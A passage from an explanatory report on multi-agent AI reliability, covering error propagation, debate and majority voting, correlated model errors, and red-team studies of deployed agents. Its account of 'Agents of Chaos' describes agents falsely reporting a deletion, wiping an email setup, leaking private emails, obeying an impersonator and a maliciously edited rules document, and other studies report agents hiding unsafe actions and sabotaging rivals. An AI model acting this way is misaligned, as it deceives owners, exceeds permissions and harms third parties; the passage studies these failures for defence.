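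Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of a problem. The rate depended on how the evidence message was damaged. No failure was silent when the message vanished or missed its deadline, because the software could detect that it was missing. When only part of the content was missing, 76.2% of failures were silent. In one run, the verifier accepted an otherwise well-formed message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. An orchestrator can accept a summary that covers only four of five contracts in the same way.

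Simple repairs worked well in a smaller study of 1,098 runs. When messages disappeared or arrived twice, automatically resending messages and removing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100%. When evidence was incomplete, checking for the required items and then consulting the source again raised success from 55.6% to 100%. Returning to the source matters because another copy of corrupted evidence contains the same corruption. When the fault also affected the replacement messages, the sequential team recovered in none of 18 runs.

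Some teams recovered without any such protection because their work involved looking again. On website-administration tasks, the worker repeatedly opened pages and read tables. The researchers examined 110 runs in which one of these readings had disappeared. The worker later received another table in 82 of them, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which it received no other table all failed.

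### Why a central agent can help or harm

The 3.2% for hierarchical teams seems to contradict other experiments. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made individual agents give wrong answers in six systems. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical structure and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. Google's comparison also favoured central checking. Trace-level amplification was 4.4 for centralised teams and 17.2 for independent ones, though it is unclear what those numbers measure.

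The experiments planted different faults in different teams. Huang and colleagues' hierarchy had one agent above two others that exchanged messages with each other, so when one gave a wrong answer, another could read it and object. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor had only one worker, so if the worker's message was lost, the supervisor had nothing to check and no other agent to ask.

In their hub experiments, Xie and colleagues found that, within the same frameworks, errors from workers mostly stopped at the hub while errors in the hub reached every agent. A central agent is a good place to catch other agents' mistakes, but it is also a single point of failure.

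Designers can keep the checking and reduce the dependence by giving the reviewer information that doesn't pass through the orchestrator, such as the real order in the invoice example. Huang and colleagues added a separate inspector agent that reviews and corrects messages, and a mechanism that lets agents challenge each other's output. With these additions, the agent teams recovered from up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents.

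### Errors that shrink on the way

Passing work from one agent to another doesn't always make it worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on how poorly its claims matched reference facts and on a language model's judgement.

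In chains of three agents, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The paper's amplification factor, the last score divided by the first, is about 0.64, and a value below 1 means the error shrank. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. From one agent to the next, agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the tracked claims and made 7.3% worse. In another 15.2% of cases, they dropped a claim or spoiled a correct one. These changes help explain how both error and accuracy could fall, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong but may also leave out something true.

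A more serious weakness of the chains as evidence of correction is that the models appear to have kept the same order throughout, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B last. Llama's average score across all its answers is 0.272413, identical to the third agent's average, and GPT-5.3's average matches the first agent's. If Llama makes fewer unsupported claims under this scoring, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another.

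A comparison with one model revising its own answer avoids part of this problem. The revised answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single answer, so rewriting probably removes some unsupported claims. This improvement is about a third of the improvement in the mixed chain.

Whether an error grows or shrinks depends on how each agent responds to it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in REPA, a model that uses measurements of individual agents to predict how errors spread. The researchers run each task with and without a planted error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input changes between the two runs and how much its output changes. These scores show how strongly an agent passes on a change in what it reads.

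In the simplest case, one number describes how much of an incoming change each agent passes on. If three agents in a row each pass on half of the change they receive, the change in the final answer is 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the original. If each enlarges the change by 20%, the final change is 1.2³, or about 1.7 times the original. REPA replaces the single number with two tables. The first estimates how changes in incoming messages combine into a change in the agent's input, and the second estimates how that change affects its output. Both cover four kinds of problem, including factual errors and irrelevance, because one kind can lead to another. REPA then combines the tables in the order in which the agents act.

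Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions with three Qwen models. They ranked the test conditions by predicted spread and by measured spread, then compared the rankings using a correlation in which 1 means identical order. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final output, which ignores the agents in between. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A developer could use REPA to find the most vulnerable arrangement, but not to forecast how much damage an error will do.

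REPA can also suggest which agent to repair. The researchers disabled one agent's role in each of six kinds of team, which cut accuracy to about 17%. They then let each method choose one agent whose instructions would be restored. Restoring REPA's choice raised accuracy to about 31%, close to the 32% of the undamaged teams. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because that agent may only have been passing on an earlier problem.

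The same experiments compared an error in one agent's input with an error in the input that all the agents share. Across the six kinds of team, an error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Even teams using the largest model lost between 21 and 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

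## Debate and voting among agents

A team can use some of its agents to correct the others. In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own. In a vote, they answer separately and a program counts the answers. Many debates also end in a vote, but by then the agents have influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### What debate does to correct answers

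Yilun Du and four colleagues described a simple form of debate in 2023. Several copies of one model answer a question and explain their reasoning. Each copy then reads the other responses and updates its answer, and after a few rounds the majority answer becomes the final one. The hope was that agents would notice flawed explanations and that sound ones would persuade agents that had made a mistake. Early studies found gains in arithmetic and strategic reasoning.

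In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether the gains hold more widely. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on each group's first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The tests covered common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA), exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The table shows gains and losses in percentage points.

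| Test | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 0 | 10 | none | 8.0 |
| MMLU | 3 | 7 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| GSM8K | 6 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, but scores on CommonSenseQA fell in all ten groups, which is hard to attribute to chance. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents went from 40% to 28%. Debate may work better for maths because agents can check each other's working line by line, whereas a common-sense question offers little to check.

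When agents changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A correct agent was most likely to give up its answer when no other agent agreed with it. This looks like conformity, but question difficulty may explain part of it. Questions that only one agent gets right tend to be hard, and an agent might abandon an uncertain answer to a hard question even if it reconsidered alone. The experiment did not include agents reconsidering alone for comparison.

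Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers and should maximise it. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, which in many cases became more common. Both versions of the prompt asked each agent for an "updated answer" after it had read the others, which may itself encourage agents to change their answers.

These models are small and old, so the exact losses are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But the experiment shows that a group can do worse with an added round of discussion than with a plain vote.

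### A taxonomy of failed debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues published a much larger collection of debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026). They ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields, typically with three, five or seven agents and at most five rounds. The agents used open-weight models, from a Llama with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS-120B. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 runs, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

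| Class of failure | What happens | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group doesn't repair an error after a chance to do so | 94.9% |
| Consensus and decision | The group agrees too early or settles on a wrong majority | 83.4% |
| Coordination | A moderator, role or procedure causes or worsens the failure | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents don't find, share or correctly use evidence | 44.5% |
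| Reasoning and understanding | An agent misreads the task or reasons badly | 43.3% |
| Communication | Agents ignore or misunderstand each other's arguments | 14.2% |

A run can belong to several classes. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels for the six classes agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 200 runs.

The 94.9% figure for failure to recover is of limited use because the taxonomy includes only runs that ended with a wrong answer, so any run in which a correction was possible counts almost automatically as a failure to recover. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, while premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that agents make mistakes in both groups, and that the groups differ in whether the agents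 recover.

Much of the gap in premature consensus between failed and successful debates may come from the labelling or from harder questions. The researchers labelled the failed debates with a prompt that assumed a failure, and the successful ones with a prompt that didn't reveal the outcome. In another part of the study, they paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect debates on the same questions and labelled both without revealing the outcome. Premature consensus appeared about equally often in both groups. Agents that agree quickly may simply have an easy question, and in the full collection, groups that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time.

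Across six of the study's datasets, the group moved from a wrong majority to a right final answer in 20.7% of debates and from a right majority to a wrong answer in 3.6%. This is a better record than in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, though some of the gain probably comes from the search and calculation tools that many of the agents had. Results also varied by task. On ethical judgements, debate turned 12.3% of outcomes from right to wrong and corrected only 3.3%.

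When only a minority of agents had the correct answer, they persuaded the group in 5.8% of debates and were overruled in 13.5%, leaving the group with a wrong answer. Counting only these two outcomes, the minority's success rate fell from about 41% in groups of three to 12% in groups of seven. The agents' stated confidence did not help identify who was right, because it rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in debates that ended wrongly and by about 6 in those that ended correctly.

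Pitre and colleagues then built a warning system that predicts failures one round ahead. It uses the pattern of answers so far, such as how evenly the group is split, who has just changed sides and how confident the agents claim to be, rather than the content of their arguments. On the 304 paired debates, it caught 69% of the cases of premature consensus, and 60% of its warnings were right. For disagreements that the group never resolved, it caught 70%, and 52% of its warnings were right. It did best at predicting that a group would get stuck after an agent answered "unknown", catching 74% of cases, with 88% of its warnings right.

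The paper's introduction calls the recall (the share of cases caught) "very high", but only crude rules that warned in almost every debate exceeded 90%. The system also predicts a type of behaviour rather than a wrong answer. The study didn't test whether a team would do better by acting on the warnings.

### Why ten copies are not ten witnesses

A vote avoids the pressure to conform because no agent sees another's answer. Voting still depends on the agents making different mistakes, but ten copies of one model share the same training and, in a team, often the same brief.

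The number of independent votes that a group is worth is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for agents that always fail together. The formula comes from the variance of the vote. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives, correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the average of the votes is as uncertain as if there were fewer of them. At a correlation of 0.3, ten votes are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 3.3.

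*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applied the formula to a mathematics competition in which one model tried each problem several times. It reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, didn't help, and that the model's accuracy on a single attempt mattered far more.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models make correlated errors, the error rate of their majority vote levels off above zero as more models are added. In the paper's mathematical model, a shared hidden factor makes all the models more likely to fail on some questions than on others. If each model errs 5% of the time and that factor gives a correlation of 0.3, a majority vote would still be wrong about 0.13% of the time even with an unlimited number of models.

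Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set and 42% in the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

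Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models. One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, and it would attract people too. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and reports that in some cases they agreed because the question was flawed. But if enough agents choose a tempting wrong answer, the vote will be wrong regardless of why the answer was tempting.

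In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. On questions with errors, the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure may be too high if it includes questions that only one model missed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. If 15 models with the same average accuracy made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

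Majority voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which scored about 75% on average. The study concludes that voting doesn't help, because the best single model scored 90.5%, but that result supports only the narrower conclusion that someone who knows which model is best is better off using it.

Panels of models that grade other models' work have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and that no way of weighting the votes could raise that number to three. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Giving a reviewer a fresh context removes the worker's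 accumulated text but not the errors the two share through their training.

In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, three copies of GPT-4o-mini voting without debate scored within about one percentage point of a single copy on all three tests. Three copies of Llama, also voting without debate, scored 6 to 11 points higher than one. Voting helps when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, because it removes those mistakes but keeps the ones the model makes every time. Testers who run a model several times on a sample of tasks to measure its consistency can therefore also learn whether voting is worth paying for.

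Giving agents better evidence can improve reliability even when adding more agents doesn't. In matched comparisons on two sets of questions that require several facts, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up sources cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

### A million steps without an error

The best demonstration of voting uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. An agent that gets 99% of its moves right would almost certainly fail within the first thousand.

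In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had agents complete a million-step disk puzzle without a mistake. Each agent handled a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it replied with the next move and the resulting position. The next agent received that position but none of the earlier reasoning, so confused text couldn't build up in the context. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

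For every move, the system kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. It discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again. The error rate was around one in a thousand for short replies but about one in ten for those longer than roughly 700 tokens, in which the model often argued in circles.

The effect of the vote follows from a short argument. Suppose the correct answer has probability p on each attempt, and there is only one wrong answer, with probability 1 − p. Every sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer ends k ahead. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer correct ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The chance that the correct answer wins is therefore 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For s steps to all succeed, assuming independent errors,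 the chance is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

The table applies this to a million steps at 99% accuracy per attempt.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely but adds only about one more model call per step. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The experiment used a lead of three votes (k = 3), which was enough because the model's accuracy on a single move was above 99%.

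The same formula implies that voting can also increase errors. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, requiring a lead of four votes makes the wrong answer win about 84% of the time. The model therefore has to be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one at every step, even in a task with a million steps.

### What made the puzzle suitable

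The researchers supplied the decomposition, and the strategy in the prompt reduced each move to a simple rule, so no agent had to plan. An agent moved the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise made the only legal move with another disk. Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of execution, separate from the insight needed to find a strategy.

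Every step was also small and had only one correct answer under this rule, so a program could compare replies by checking for exact matches. Voting on longer sequences of moves would have worked much worse. An agent asked for 100 moves at once would usually get at least one wrong, even with 99% accuracy on each move, and most of the wrong replies would differ from each other. The system would need many more attempts before any answer built up a lead, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

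The errors were close to independent, though the evidence for this is mixed. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong in both. But with errors on only about one move in a thousand, independent errors would rarely coincide in a sample that size, so the trial rules out only a strong correlation. In the full run, when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding those replies removed some of the excess.

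One move needed 18 votes before the correct answer won. In both of the wrong replies that the paper prints, the agent placed disk 13 on a peg as though disk 14 were on top, when the top disk was actually the much smaller disk 2. A slightly more confusing position could have made this misreading the most likely answer, and more votes would then have confirmed it.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve this puzzle faster and without mistakes. They chose it because it made every error easy to measure. In a first attempt at a more general method, agents also broke each problem into parts themselves, voting on how to do it. This solved all the multiplications of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six digits. Multiplication is harder to break into parts than the Hanoi puzzle, but it still has one right answer.

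### Voting on business tasks

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), by Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a vendor of agent software, applies the same idea to office work. The system breaks a job into small actions and has five agents, running on different models, perform each one. A program groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group is too small, the system adds agents, up to 13.

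The paper claims 3.4 errors per million actions, the target of the manufacturing quality standard Six Sigma, when checking invoices, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. This figure is calculated from an assumed 5% error rate per agent, so it doesn't show that voting works on tasks far beyond puzzles. According to an appendix, the error rates follow from the binomial formula, which gives the chance that a majority of independent agents will be wrong. The paper gives no count of graded actions, and confirming such a low rate would take millions of them.

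The calculation also has problems. The formula gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 agents, so 3.4 is only the target. In addition, the system uses 13 agents only when the first five disagree enough. By the same formula, at least four of the first five would be wrong about 30 times per million. If their wrong answers matched, as the calculation assumes, the system would accept the vote without calling the other eight.

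Correlation between agents' errors matters far more. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different models' errors at about 0.08, which is low given the other studies' evidence of shared mistakes. Even at that level, their equation for correlated errors gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target. They say the target can be met with a correlation of up to 0.99, but solving their equation correctly for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

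Voting can still be useful for invoices. In one example from the paper, the system had to compare 15 line items with a contract. It split the job into eight actions, and on one of them four agents overruled a fifth that had added up a column incorrectly. Voting handles this kind of slip well because other agents are unlikely to make the same one. However, the workflows in the paper had only six to eight actions, and the paper lists open-ended tasks without an objectively correct answer as a limitation.

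Votes on software repairs are hard to count. Two good repairs of the invoice-date bug might have no line of code in common, so counting identical answers would treat them as competing answers. Grouping answers by similarity could combine two repairs that look almost the same but use different time zones. Running the repairs on real orders would be a better test than a vote. If every agent had received the orchestrator's false statement that the database stores local time, ten of them could agree on the same wrong repair.

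Voting can still help with narrow questions inside a larger job, such as which time zone the database uses. The votes are more informative if the agents look at different evidence, for example if one reads the database settings and another examines a real order. A split vote is useful too. In one of Lyzr's examples, five agents divided three to two over whether a security problem was "critical" or "high". Four more agents made it six to three for "critical", and the disagreement prompted a person to review the case even though the system had decided.

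## Six agents left running for two weeks

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six personal assistants built on language models that ran for two weeks in February. Each had its own email account, remembered earlier conversations and took messages from people who wanted different things. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper presents eleven main cases and five more in which the agents resisted an attempt to mislead them.

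The researchers later revised the text and linked it to the logs. In the revision, they corrected the paper's best-known finding, the length of time two agents kept each other talking, from at least nine days to about an hour.

### How the agents were set up

The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that Summer Yue was using when she lost her email. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and shared a Discord server. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had an owner with authority over it (Jarvis's was fictional), but other researchers could also write to it on Discord or by email.

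OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions and memories in text files. The harness inserts the instructions into the context on every turn, which protects them from compaction. But the agents could edit all of these files, so anyone who persuaded an agent to change one could also alter its behaviour in later conversations.

People started most of the agents' actions, so the agents were less independent than the setup suggests. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, or run a job at a set time, but scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February. Even afterwards, the agents rarely scheduled anything unless their owners told them to. One agent was told to check email and respond when appropriate, but it kept replying to emails it had already answered, because the order didn't say when an email counted as dealt with. Getting the order right took several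 days, and the researchers eventually limited it to unread messages.

OpenClaw's documentation assumes a single trusted operator, as Futurism's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* points out. In their revised text, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations and gave the agents more access than the default settings allow. Their results therefore apply to a shared and loosely restricted agent, not to OpenClaw used as its developers intended.

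### An email that stayed in the mailbox

Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when she kept pressing, it offered to reset its email account, asked her to confirm, and wiped the email setup on its own machine. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found that the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. He had to reinstall the email software by hand.

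Ash asked the person making the request for confirmation, but not the owner, who stood to lose the email software. It also didn't check the mailbox afterwards, which would have shown that the reset hadn't deleted the message. The first version of the paper says in places that Ash deleted a mail server, which the revised version corrects to the local email program.

The false report then spread. The next day Ash's owner asked it to post a summary of what had happened, and it wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that "Nuclear options work". An agent outside the lab put Ash on an "arrests" list for accessing and deleting the password without authorisation. Ash had not deleted the password, and Shapira had sent it voluntarily. The other agent probably relied on Ash's post and added an accusation of theft to the false claim of deletion.

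Ash made similar false statements to a researcher whose name it had published without his consent. It told him that its record of him was gone, but it had only removed names from its files, and the conversation was still in its context. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next message. It couldn't keep that promise because the harness gave it no way to block messages.

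The same researcher rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash's owner then told it that it could stay, and it immediately agreed to that too. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. That is plausible, but they didn't compare Ash with a model trained differently.

Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred". The researchers attribute these failures to the company that hosts its model, Kimi. A user who sees only that message can't tell whether the model, the harness or the provider caused the failure.

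### Whose instructions counted

The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for Shapira without their owner's consent. Another researcher complained to Ash about a lost message and claimed to be short of time. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it.

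Doug and Mira also agreed to remember every conversation with Shapira, and each kept a growing file about her. About ten emails with large attachments then stopped the email server. Neither agent had warned the owner about the storage they were using.

Each of these failures could have happened with a single agent. In most of them, the harness ran a tool without first checking the sender against a list of permissions. The instruction files named the owner, but the model had to infer from the conversation who was speaking and what that person was allowed to request. Jarvis also needed a filter on outgoing messages, because whether it refused depended on how the researcher worded the request. A program that searches for Social Security numbers would have found this one regardless of the wording.

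In another case, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused to cooperate in the channel where they had already been talking. But it accepted the name when the researcher contacted it in a new private channel, where it didn't have the earlier conversation in its context. It then overwrote its own instruction and memory files and gave the researcher administrative control.

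Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. Checking the sender's ID against the owner's in the harness code would be safer, because these agents could edit their instructions and a persuasive message has no effect on ordinary code.

The researchers argue that the problem is more fundamental, since a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and can't reliably authenticate either. The model does have this limit, but the harness can identify which account sent a message and block an action on that basis. This check helps less when the agent has saved a hostile document as one of its rules, as Ash later did.

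### A loop that lasted an hour

The researchers tried four times to start an endless loop. They first asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped sensibly after about three minutes. Then they asked it to watch a file that it also had to keep updating. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

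In the third attempt, Ash and Flux were supposed to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code publicly so the two could compare. Ash described the mistake accurately but didn't intervene. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. A harness that clearly marked an agent's own messages could have prevented it.

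In the last attempt, a researcher told both agents to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. The instruction had no stopping condition, and both agents obeyed it. They designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which the researcher hadn't requested, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Here the exchange needed both agents, because each reply triggered the next. A limit on the number of turns would have ended it regardless of what the agents wrote.

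The paper's first version reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. According to the revised text, the agents shut down their own relay jobs after about an hour on 8 February. The error was probably found when Chris Wendler had Claude Code compare the paper with the logs, which Shapira (2026) describes on a summary page for *Agents of Chaos*. The correction changes what the case shows, because the agents stopped without human help. Token use was also small in either version, since 60,000 tokens is only about 45,000 words. The two background programs are better evidence that an agent can turn a short request into permanent work.

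Before these experiments, the agents' owner had also mistaken a long exchange for an endless loop and shut Flux down. A user had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

### What one agent passed to another

The clearest case of an unsafe practice passing between agents began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a website where the researcher could edit it. The researcher later added harmful instructions, presented as rules for special days.

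According to the first version of the paper, Ash readily complied. According to the revised version, it refused about half the time, and the researcher then reworded the instructions until it complied in every case. Ash tried to make Flux shut down by emailing it, removed people from the server and, without being prompted, shared the link with Jarvis. The owner never had to approve the rules, and the harness didn't keep a fixed copy of them, so each later edit took effect without review.

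Shapira and colleagues describe the shared link as extending the attacker's control to a second agent. But they don't report that Jarvis followed the document or that Flux shut down, so the paper shows only that Ash exposed both agents to bad instructions.

In a test after the two weeks, Shapira posed as Ash's owner, made a false accusation against someone and told Ash to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash sent the warning to its email contacts without questioning the accusation. Within minutes, several people who received it asked Shapira about it.

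Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* that Claude agents in controlled tests by Anthropic sabotaged their rivals and escalated to self-replicating malware. Anthropic designed those tests to study conflict between agents, whereas Ash and Flux had no competing goals until a researcher gave them some.

### Requests the agents refused

Warnings can also spread through a shared channel. Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work, Doug recognised the request and warned Mira that it was part of an attempt to probe their systems. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests.

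Doug, a second agent, gave this useful help without being told to. However, the researchers found no record of the new rule in Mira's memory files, so the change Mira had announced might not last beyond the conversation.

Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers. The first command it suggested produced a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. Mira thought this was suspicious, opened the file and found a test meant to block bots. Doug then suggested another address, which worked. The bad advice did no damage because Mira checked the result before using it.

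Ash rejected more than fourteen attempts to override its rules or make it spread hidden instructions to other agents, and it wouldn't forge the sender of an email. Jarvis had earlier given the researcher stored emails, but it refused to alter them for the same person. These requests were recognisably harmful, while many of the successful ones looked like ordinary office work.

Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right, but their check was weak because they asked for confirmation from the same Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. If the account had really been stolen, both would have been wrong. A phone call to the owner would have been independent evidence.

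### From possible failures to measured rates

Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often each failure happens, and a single example shows only that a failure is possible. The participants were looking for weaknesses, could reword a request after a refusal, and didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

The study can't rank the two models either. Ash appears in about half of the sixteen cases because researchers tested it most, and the Claude agents faced different requests.

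Other researchers have used the cases to build more systematic tests, such as the safety benchmark *ClawSafety* (2026). Two more studies measured how often agents fail in related ways under controlled conditions.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to ordinary obstacles, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load, when no one is trying to mislead them. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agents did something unsafe, such as getting around access controls or contacting strangers. They hid or failed to mention half of this behaviour when reporting to the user. Ash faced a similar obstacle, a missing deletion tool, but also had a person urging it on.

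The 64.9% figure depends heavily on which obstacles the researchers chose. More than half of the GPT-5 runs with an error involved a missing web page, which often led to intrusive searches. In the 72 GPT-5 runs where a page loaded but lacked the requested details, the researchers counted at most four serious incidents. A language model also did most of the labelling.

In one trial run, an agent using GPT-5.2 couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it collected every text file from his public code repositories. One file contained a safety test with requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and campus security eventually became involved.

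Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. For each incident they also built a control that differed only in lacking the hazard blamed in the report. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

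The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. These rates apply to situations that had already gone wrong once, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

One of the rebuilt incidents is the Replit deletion. In the reconstruction, the agent has to fix a bug, and the project's tests use the live database. Current models wiped the data in about half of these runs, but in none of the 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database. This supports Replit's decision to separate its databases, although a reconstruction without the company's logs can't establish what the original agent did.

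Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. *Agents of Chaos* had twenty researchers looking for weaknesses, so it probably gives manipulation more weight than it has among reported accidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues also tried following each tool result with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. The warning reduced the rate of harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%.

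## How Anthropic, Cognition and Cursor divide work among agents

In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build teams of agents. A day later, Anthropic published advice that seemed to conflict with this, describing a research product in which a team of agents had easily outperformed a single agent. In January 2026, Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, reported running hundreds of them on one project. All three companies were describing their own products, and outsiders can't check most of their figures, but the companies also reported many problems.

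### A game built by two agents

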